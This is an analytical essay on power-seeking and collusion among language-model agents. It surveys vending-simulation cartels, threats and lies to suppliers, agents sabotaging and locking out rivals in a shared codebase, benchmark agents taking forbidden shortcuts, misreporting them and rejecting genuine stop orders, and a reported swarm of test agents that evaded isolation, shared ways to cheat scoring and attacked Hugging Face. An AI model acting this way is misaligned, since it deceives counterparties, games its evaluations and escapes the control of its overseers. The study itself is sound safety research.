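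Opus 4.7 earned more than Opus 4.6 in the solo test and behaved in much the same way, but it lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a comment by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman is not a neutral judge, but Andon Labs later found that GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, so a model can win this game without joining a cartel.

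The more capable of these models did not behave worse in Anthropic's general tests. Anthropic's automated audit puts a model through many simulated situations and scores how badly it behaves. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 behaved modestly better than Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview better than both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls it the most capable model the company had trained and, by essentially every available measure, the best-aligned. The models' ruthlessness appeared in a competition that rewarded it, as the incentive explanation predicts.

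### What Anthropic left out of Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 followed in late May. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) says that part of Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on robustness against other agents that try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anthropic found that this part had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8's training.

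Most of the ruthless tactics then disappeared. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reports that it found none of the earlier lying about refunds or use of supplies to control a competitor. The model also became much worse at business. These are the average final balances in the solo test, at two settings for how much a model reasons:

| Model | Max effort | High effort |
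|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty for long periods, and in the Arena it refused to lower its prices even after sales had stopped. Some of its trouble had a cause other than the missing training. At Max effort it used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text a model writes while thinking) as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more often, and Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things.

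This comparison comes closest so far to separating the effects of training from those of capability, because Opus 4.8 was more capable than Opus 4.7 in most other respects. It scored higher on nearly all of Anthropic's evaluations, including a test of office workflows, such as updating customer records, in which it completed 15.5% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 9.9%. If general ability were enough to make a model seek control over its rivals, Opus 4.8 should have done so at least as much as Opus 4.7.

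The result fits the competition explanation better. Training a model to do well in business against hostile agents seems to have made it better at business and more ruthless, and leaving out that training reduced both. The incentive explanation also fits, since the same training could have taught the model which tactics are profitable. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to put Opus 4.7 in a market where controlling a rival brought no profit and see whether it still tried to control one.

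Developers also change many things between one model and the next, so this comparison was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic has not said how much of the dishonesty it attributes to the missing part. That part also taught skills an agent needs to gain power. A seller that overpays for stock and leaves its own machine empty can't act as a wholesaler to others. The comparison therefore separates ruthlessness from general capability but not from business skill. A better test would be to train two copies of one model on the same business tasks, penalise deception and coercion in only one, and compare them.

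### The cartels that remained

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, although less often than its predecessors. In one case it agreed to a competitor's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Anthropic had counted price collusion among the concerning behaviours of Opus 4.6, so its system card is too generous when it reports that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour seen in other recent models.

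Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened other sellers with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price. It warned one seller that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that the seller would run out of money first. Using threats to dictate a rival's prices is a way of controlling that rival, much like the threat to cut off supplies, although Andon Labs did not class it as power-seeking. So the change in training seems to have removed some forms of coercion but not others.

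When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, its written reasoning was usually about the risk of punishment. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what causes a model's behaviour, but if it does here, Opus 4.8 would probably collude more in a market where it expected no punishment.

### Fable 5

Some of the old tactics returned with Claude Fable 5, which came out less than two weeks after Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The model also lied to a supplier, claiming that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

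Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs and was the only one to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

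Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more chances to propose a deal. That does not fully explain the difference, because Fable 5 also coordinated more than twice as often per email as Opus 4.8.

Fable 5's private reasoning was often inconsistent. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed reports that in another case, the model refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' higher prices. Yet it would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is harmful.

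Greater capability doesn't clearly explain the return of these tactics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the underlying model as the most capable the company had trained, but Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test at every effort level and finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. A model can evidently plan to make a rival dependent without being good at the game, so Opus 4.8's lack of business skill is less likely to be the whole reason it made no such plan.

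Training may again be responsible. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. If Fable 5 received some of that training, it only partly succeeded in keeping the model ethical.

Both models sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real, whereas Opus 4.8 sometimes behaved better because it thought the simulation might punish collusion. Neither response shows what the model would do in a real business.

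### Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3

In late July, Andon Labs reported on a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models emailed each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices once they learned that they would compete on a busy San Francisco street.

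All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. In TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

An invented example shows how much a seller can gain by undercutting an agreed price by a penny. Suppose 30 customers a day buy from the cheapest seller and divide evenly when prices are equal. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each serves 10 customers and makes a profit of $6.50 a day. If Sol charges $2.14, it serves all 30 and makes $19.20. The extra $12.70 is about two days' profit under the agreement. If the others respond with a price war that wipes out everyone's profits, breaking the agreement was a mistake unless the year was nearly over. If they take a week to respond, Sol gains about $89, or nearly 14 days' profit under the agreement.

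Cheating is therefore most profitable when the victim is slow to find out. The Japanese site TechFeed, which summarises TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many agreements each model made.

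Opus 5 also tried to influence its rivals' prices. Without being told to, it began selling wholesale and offered other sellers bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is milder than what Mythos Preview did, because a rival that refuses a discount is no worse off than before. The arrangement could become coercive if the rival stopped dealing with other suppliers. Unlike Opus 4.6, Opus 5 didn't falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints from customers who were owed one and lied to suppliers about having better offers.

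TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the competition with a record average balance of $11,182. The figure may instead come from the solo test, where it would narrowly beat Opus 4.7's $10,937.

Anthropic's audit was again more favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls the model the company's most aligned so far on that measure. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave well in most situations but badly when its instructions reward only profit. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs warned against dismissing the results as a game, TechFeed reports. He argued that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably do the same.

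In 2026, the most ruthless tactics did not increase steadily with capability. They appeared in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, became harsher in Mythos Preview, largely disappeared in the more broadly capable Opus 4.8, and returned in Fable 5 and Opus 5. GPT-5.5 avoided cartels, but its successor, Sol, proposed one and then broke it.

### Collusion without messages

The Arena's agents came from different models, but Anthropic's researchers have also studied groups made up of copies of one model. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers with identical costs each set a price and try to maximise their own profit. In the textbook version, buyers go to the cheapest seller. If the game lasts one round, prices fall to cost, because any seller charging more would lose its customers to a slightly cheaper one.

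The agents began to collude almost at once when they had a private channel for messages, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Copies of a model tend to make similar choices, which may make this kind of coordination easier. In one early experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a shared project the same name. But similarity can also hurt them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. In another test, agents submitting jobs to a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. Each agent was trying to get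 its own work done, and none gained control of the others.

### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic also created a direct conflict by instructing three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about each other. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work and protected their own. They wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. They also disguised their own programs as someone else's and locked other agents out of their accounts.

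The researchers sorted the runs into four kinds by outcome. In some, one agent won by force, usually by removing the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up, or the agents agreed to a truce. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

Outcomes differed greatly between models. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful endings, agents apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to decide.

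Anthropic is cautious about taking this as evidence that more capable models are more peaceful, because Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out before making peace. A more capable agent can negotiate better but can also use force more quickly, and a real project could suffer a lot of damage before the truce. Anthropic thinks the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. If so, better understanding of other agents reduced conflict here, as it did among the learning-aware agents in CleanUp-lite.

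Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the model that planned to make a rival dependent in the vending simulation also ended almost all of its conflicts over the codebase in a truce. Agents in the Arena were told that they were competing and that only the most profitable would survive. The agents in the codebase had no such instruction, and once they discovered that they were following different orders, they had little to gain from fighting on. This contrast favours the incentive explanation over a general desire for power.

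In several runs, Mythos 5's agents settled the matter with a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents let it take over the code, avoiding a fight as red deer stags often do. But they also abandoned what their users had asked for because of a contest that none of those users had approved.

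### Why this is not a struggle for rank

Each agent in the codebase had orders that it could not carry out while the others carried out theirs, so stopping them helped it finish its task. An agent that wanted rank would want the others to yield even when it didn't need them to. The experiment never put the agents in that situation. Researchers could do so by letting the winner finish its rewrite and then checking whether it gave the others their access back, which is a version of the test suggested by LeCun's coffee robot.

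A single four-hour conflict also can't show whether an agent that gave way would keep yielding to the same opponent later. The three agents were copies of one model, so their different outcomes probably came from timing and chance, as they did among the identical learners in Chicken Coop.

Some of the conduct still counts as power-seeking, because rewriting a program does not normally require locking colleagues out of their accounts. In one run, Mythos Preview described revoking the others' access as "very aggressive" but raised the possibility that the alternative was an endless conflict, although it could also have stopped and asked a human.

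### Do leaders or ranks emerge?

None of these experiments was designed to test whether language-model agents form a hierarchy on their own. Counts of cartels and broken agreements don't show which agents usually yield to which others.

In a 2024 experiment, Gordon Dai and colleagues put language-model agents in a simulated struggle for survival to test Thomas Hobbes's theory that people accept a ruler to escape constant conflict. The agents fought at first, then submitted to a single ruler and lived in peace. But the researchers had given the agents psychological drives, so the result does not show that a capable model would seek to rule without those drives. The agents may also have been reproducing a famous theory from their model's training data.

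Anthropic tested the effect of appointing a leader. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams, some received a list of teams to form, and some had one agent as chief executive, which was to give the others their assignments. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad. Members of a group have little practical reason to follow a leader who doesn't help them do better work.

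With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but many of these clashed and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent avoided conflict by keeping to its own files. This resembles a convention of respecting ownership more than a hierarchy, since every agent has its own territory and none has authority over the rest. Only the newer Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

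Agents can also divide up work without anyone in charge. In another test, 45 agents searched software for security flaws and discussed their findings on a shared forum. They built their own tools, and some came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. A separate agent appointed by the researchers decided which findings counted, so none of the 45 could gain that authority.

If ranks did form, they might rest on prestige instead of force, with agents deferring to those who know more. One of Anthropic's tests is relevant to whether they do. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts held by only one agent each favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always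 right. In most models, then, useful knowledge gave an agent little influence, either because it didn't speak up or because the others didn't listen.

Researchers could study rank more directly by adapting the Chicken Coop experiment to language-model agents that remember past encounters. They could include models of different ability to test whether more capable agents reach the top ranks.

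## How often language-model agents seek power in tests and in real incidents

In the vending-machine and shared-codebase cases, agents came into conflict with rivals. Two 2026 benchmarks instead gave single agents ordinary computer work, and both found that the agents rarely took access, resources or shortcuts that the work didn't call for.

### Running a server

In SysAdmin, Azarm and colleagues made seven models administrators of a simulated Linux server. Each run had ten tasks, such as setting up a login service or finding the program using the most processing power. A model had up to 25 turns per task, remembered the earlier tasks and saw its test results as it worked. Extra power might make a task easier, but no task required it.

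The instructions came in four versions. The first described only the work, the second included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, the third included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and the fourth included both. The seven models attempted 2,800 tasks in total, with ten runs of each version.

An AI judge flagged 51 tasks (1.82%) for power-seeking. Two human reviewers rejected 11 of these, which left 40 (1.4%). Azarm and colleagues then estimated a rate for each model, adjusted for the judge's errors:

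| Model | Estimated rate of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, between 75% and 81% depending on the version, but sought power in only about 1% of them. However, three companies each had two models in the test, and in each pair the smaller or faster model sought power less often. Greater ability might therefore increase power-seeking among models from the same company. But only Gemini 2.5 Pro had more than a few cases, and Azarm and colleagues think some of those were hallucinations. After finishing a task, the model would read the name of the next one in the queue, guess what it involved and start work. Grok 4 Fast may have had no cases partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five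 turns.

Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0% of tasks they finished within five turns. A model that is stuck has more reason to look for extra access and more turns in which to find it.

The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate, which was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% with neither addition. But it did affect Opus 4.6, which went back to repair earlier tasks when it detected that its pass rate had fallen to 69%. These repairs counted as self-preservation, but they also served the goal in the instructions. The model always finished its assigned task first and never hid what it was doing.

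The true rate of power-seeking may be higher than the low overall rate reported, because the judge might have missed subtle cases. It flagged all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and ignore signals to stop, but those cases were blatant. Reviewers agreed with the judge on a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks and on further samples of unstated size, and Azarm and colleagues assume that it missed nothing in all 2,749 unflagged tasks. Finding no misses in 51 tasks would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, or about 160 missed cases.

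The rate also leaves out the most common kind of disobedience. In some runs, a message with the correct security code told the model to abandon its task. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these messages, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include resisting termination, but they scored these refusals separately. Opus 4.6 treated the code as stolen by an attacker, so its refusals don't show that it was trying to gain power. Still, a person with a genuine reason to stop it would often have failed.

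Azarm and colleagues also looked for signs that models had recognised the test, but they give no count.

### When the official procedure fails

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave models more concrete temptations in seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the instructions did not mention. In one, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits. The model can scale back the team's services and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included overriding a maintenance pause and disabling a scheduled shutdown. A program checked the final state of the computer, so the main results did not depend on an AI judge.

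Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 (5.1%):

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, and the agent is under observation | 6 (2.9%) |
| Forbidden, and the task is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, critical and with existential stakes | 3 (1.4%) |
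| Rules are vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden, but the official procedure cannot succeed | 37 (17.6%) |

The two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut come close to a direct test of the incentive explanation. Permission was the same in both, but models took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't. A model that wanted resources or control for their own sake should have taken them in both. (These 18 runs broke no rule, so the number of violations is lower than 86.)

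Models took the shortcut most often when they could not finish the task any other way. In one such run, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Raising the stakes did not clearly change how often models took the shortcut.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had AI models examine the 86 cases, and the models found that the shortcut had a task-related purpose in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the rules or another document that set limits before taking the shortcut. Some agents then misreported what they had done, as when Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

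The most capable models did not have the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. Together they account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The company that made a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is, as in Affonso's cooperation games, but two models per company is too few to be sure.

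A small follow-up suggests that simple measures can make models less likely to take the shortcut. On three tasks where the official procedure could not succeed, the two Gemini models took it in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report problems instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18. Giving them an approved way to record that the task was blocked also reduced it to 4 of 18.

Models rarely showed signs of recognising the test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases in the 1,680 transcripts, and in 10 of them the model did not take the shortcut. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a safety test but took the shortcut anyway. Models may, however, recognise a test without saying so.

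### Does reinforcement learning make models seek power?

Neither benchmark separates the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences between models. Yufei He and colleagues studied that effect in a 2025 paper, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, by comparing models trained directly to succeed at tasks, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human judgements of their answers. They expected the first group to pursue instrumental goals more, and they described one model that pursued self-replication when given the task of making money.

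Self-copying could plausibly help a model make money, so this example fits the incentive explanation. But the two groups of models differ in more than their training, so a difference in their behavior would not show that reinforcement learning caused it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also rate this benchmark as less realistic than their own, and consider it to measure a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do.

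### From one agent to many

A low rate for single agents can still produce frequent incidents. If a model seeks power in 1.4% of tasks and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks is 76%. Cases are not independent when agents communicate, because one agent's discovery can reach all the others. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

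Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned about such effects in 2025, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They distinguished three ways for groups of agents to fail:

- Miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion, when agents cooperate and people don't want them to.

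Hammond and colleagues also listed seven risk factors. One is selection pressure, where competition and repeated deployment may favour undesirable behaviour, as in the competition explanation. Another is emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. Hammond and colleagues wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet appeared, and criticised developers for testing systems in isolation. SysAdmin and Instrumental Choices both test one agent at a time, so they can't measure these dynamics.

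A group of agents can do what its members would refuse to do, as a real case shows. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the foundation published in August 2026, that a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking parts and gave them to separate Claude agents. Testing whether one agent refuses harmful requests would not reveal this weakness. People organised these agents, but a much larger group organised itself in July 2026.

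### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but some found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

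METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators used AI to sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
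| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scoring was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them closely.

Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most already had the correct answers through cheating, but acted on the mistaken belief that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. The attack therefore did nothing to improve their scores.

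Breaking into another company's systems goes far beyond a test exercise, so this was power-seeking in the sense used here. The incentive explanation accounts for most of it, since the agents sought access that they thought would help them pass. Their beliefs about the test led them to attack, whereas the usual worry about a model recognising a test is that it will behave better than normal.

Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to get a passing score. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the program that kept collecting keys it could no longer use. But the agents had not yet found a way to pass, and general access might still have helped them. We can't tell from this incident whether they would have given up that access after passing.

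### Following the group

The agents mostly helped each other. They shared discoveries that didn't benefit their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some accepted a high risk of failing so that the others could learn from their experiments. One promised to take part in such an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay. Another agent pressured it, arguing that it had little chance of passing anyway and that the results would save hundreds of others. The first agent then seems to have decided to go ahead for much the same reasons.

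Leaders also emerged without anyone appointing them. One agent took over the notes of another with the same task, divided the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had assignments that traced back to it. Agents also claimed particular jobs as their own and could veto a plan or ask others to wait.

The leaders had influence over other agents, but there is little sign that they kept it through threats. Agents followed them because the assignments seemed useful or because they treated messages from the group as instructions. This influence was closer to prestige than to dominance, although some recruiters did apply pressure. Agents also came into conflict when they overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and, in one case, impersonated another agent, apparently by accident.

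The agents had little reason to compete in this test. One agent's pass did not lower another's score, so an agent lost little by sharing a way to cheat. If only the best agent in the group could have passed, each would have had a reason to keep its discoveries to itself.

Peers also weakened the agents' objections. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought an action was unauthorised, then continued when another agent wrote that it could go ahead. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. A few refused, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

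These figures may exaggerate how much the group changed its members. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so some agents may have used their peers to justify what they were inclined to do anyway. The agents' self-sacrifice is better evidence of influence, because a selfish cheat would have no reason for it. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same model the same impossible tasks with and without peers who were already attacking. METR had no access to the main model for such an experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

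OpenAI found in its technical investigation of the incident that agents were more likely to join the message board if they had harder tasks or used more reasoning. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. More reasoning may have made agents better at finding the board or given them more time to look, much as power-seeking in SysAdmin was more common in tasks that took many turns. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, or that more capable models were more inclined to join.

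The figures also do not estimate what would happen in ordinary use, because the agents ran with reduced safeguards in a test that rewarded breaking into software. In a later evaluation based on the same test, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

### What different kinds of training might produce

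Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, thinks the way developers reward groups of agents will affect how those groups fail. His argument covers cooperation, competition, and a middle case in which agents share a task but earn different rewards.

Developers already train agents to carry out parts of a larger job for a coordinating agent. Anderson expects this kind of fully cooperative training to make agents defer to a group, which would make large-scale collusion easier. The July incident supports part of this, because OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to work together. More serious forms of that communication, such as sharing prohibited data, became much more common over one training run.

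Anderson reports that OpenAI believes cooperative training played an important role in making agents defer to each other, but OpenAI's published explanation concerns communication rather than deference. METR mentions one researcher's observation that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed requests from others, but METR did not investigate this. The link between cooperative training and deference is therefore plausible but untested. Anderson also conjectures that agents rewarded for brief messages may develop a style that people find hard to monitor.

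If developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a shared task, Anderson expects agents to free-ride, claim credit falsely and try to hide their work so that others can't take credit for it, but he cites no case of this. To see the incentive, suppose two agents each do half the work and share a reward of 10 in proportion to their recorded contributions. If one gets its record changed to show 70%, it gains 2 points without doing any more work, and its partner loses 2. This would make agents fight over credit, but they wouldn't need to control each other.

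Anderson predicts that competitive training will produce conflict and attempts to gain power and influence over other agents. His main evidence is that Claude's ruthless tactics in Vending-Bench Arena disappeared after Anthropic removed part of its business training. This is relevant, but he overstates it, because Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and threatened rivals. He also cites Anthropic's conflict over a shared codebase, but that came from incompatible orders, so it doesn't show what competitive training does. His prediction that more of this training will produce more extreme behaviour remains conjecture.

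He also expects a conflict between making agents resist manipulation by other agents and keeping them open to correction by people, because agents that resist manipulation may hold on to their goals more firmly. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help prevent another July incident. SysAdmin suggests that the danger is real, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 rejected genuine orders to stop because they doubted where the orders came from.

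Anderson's most speculative claim is that groups of rogue agents will tend to become more ambitious. He argues that agents with ambitious goals need more help, and that attempts to shut groups down will leave the most persistent ones. His example is that OpenAI erased the agents' first message board without understanding what it was, and agents later built another.

But this is weak evidence of selection between groups. METR found that the agent that started the main board in July did not know about an earlier board, so the new group seems to have arisen independently rather than survived the purge. If anything passed from the first group to the second, it was probably through the model's training. The July agents also never adopted a more ambitious goal and, as Anderson acknowledges, kept trying to pass their test.
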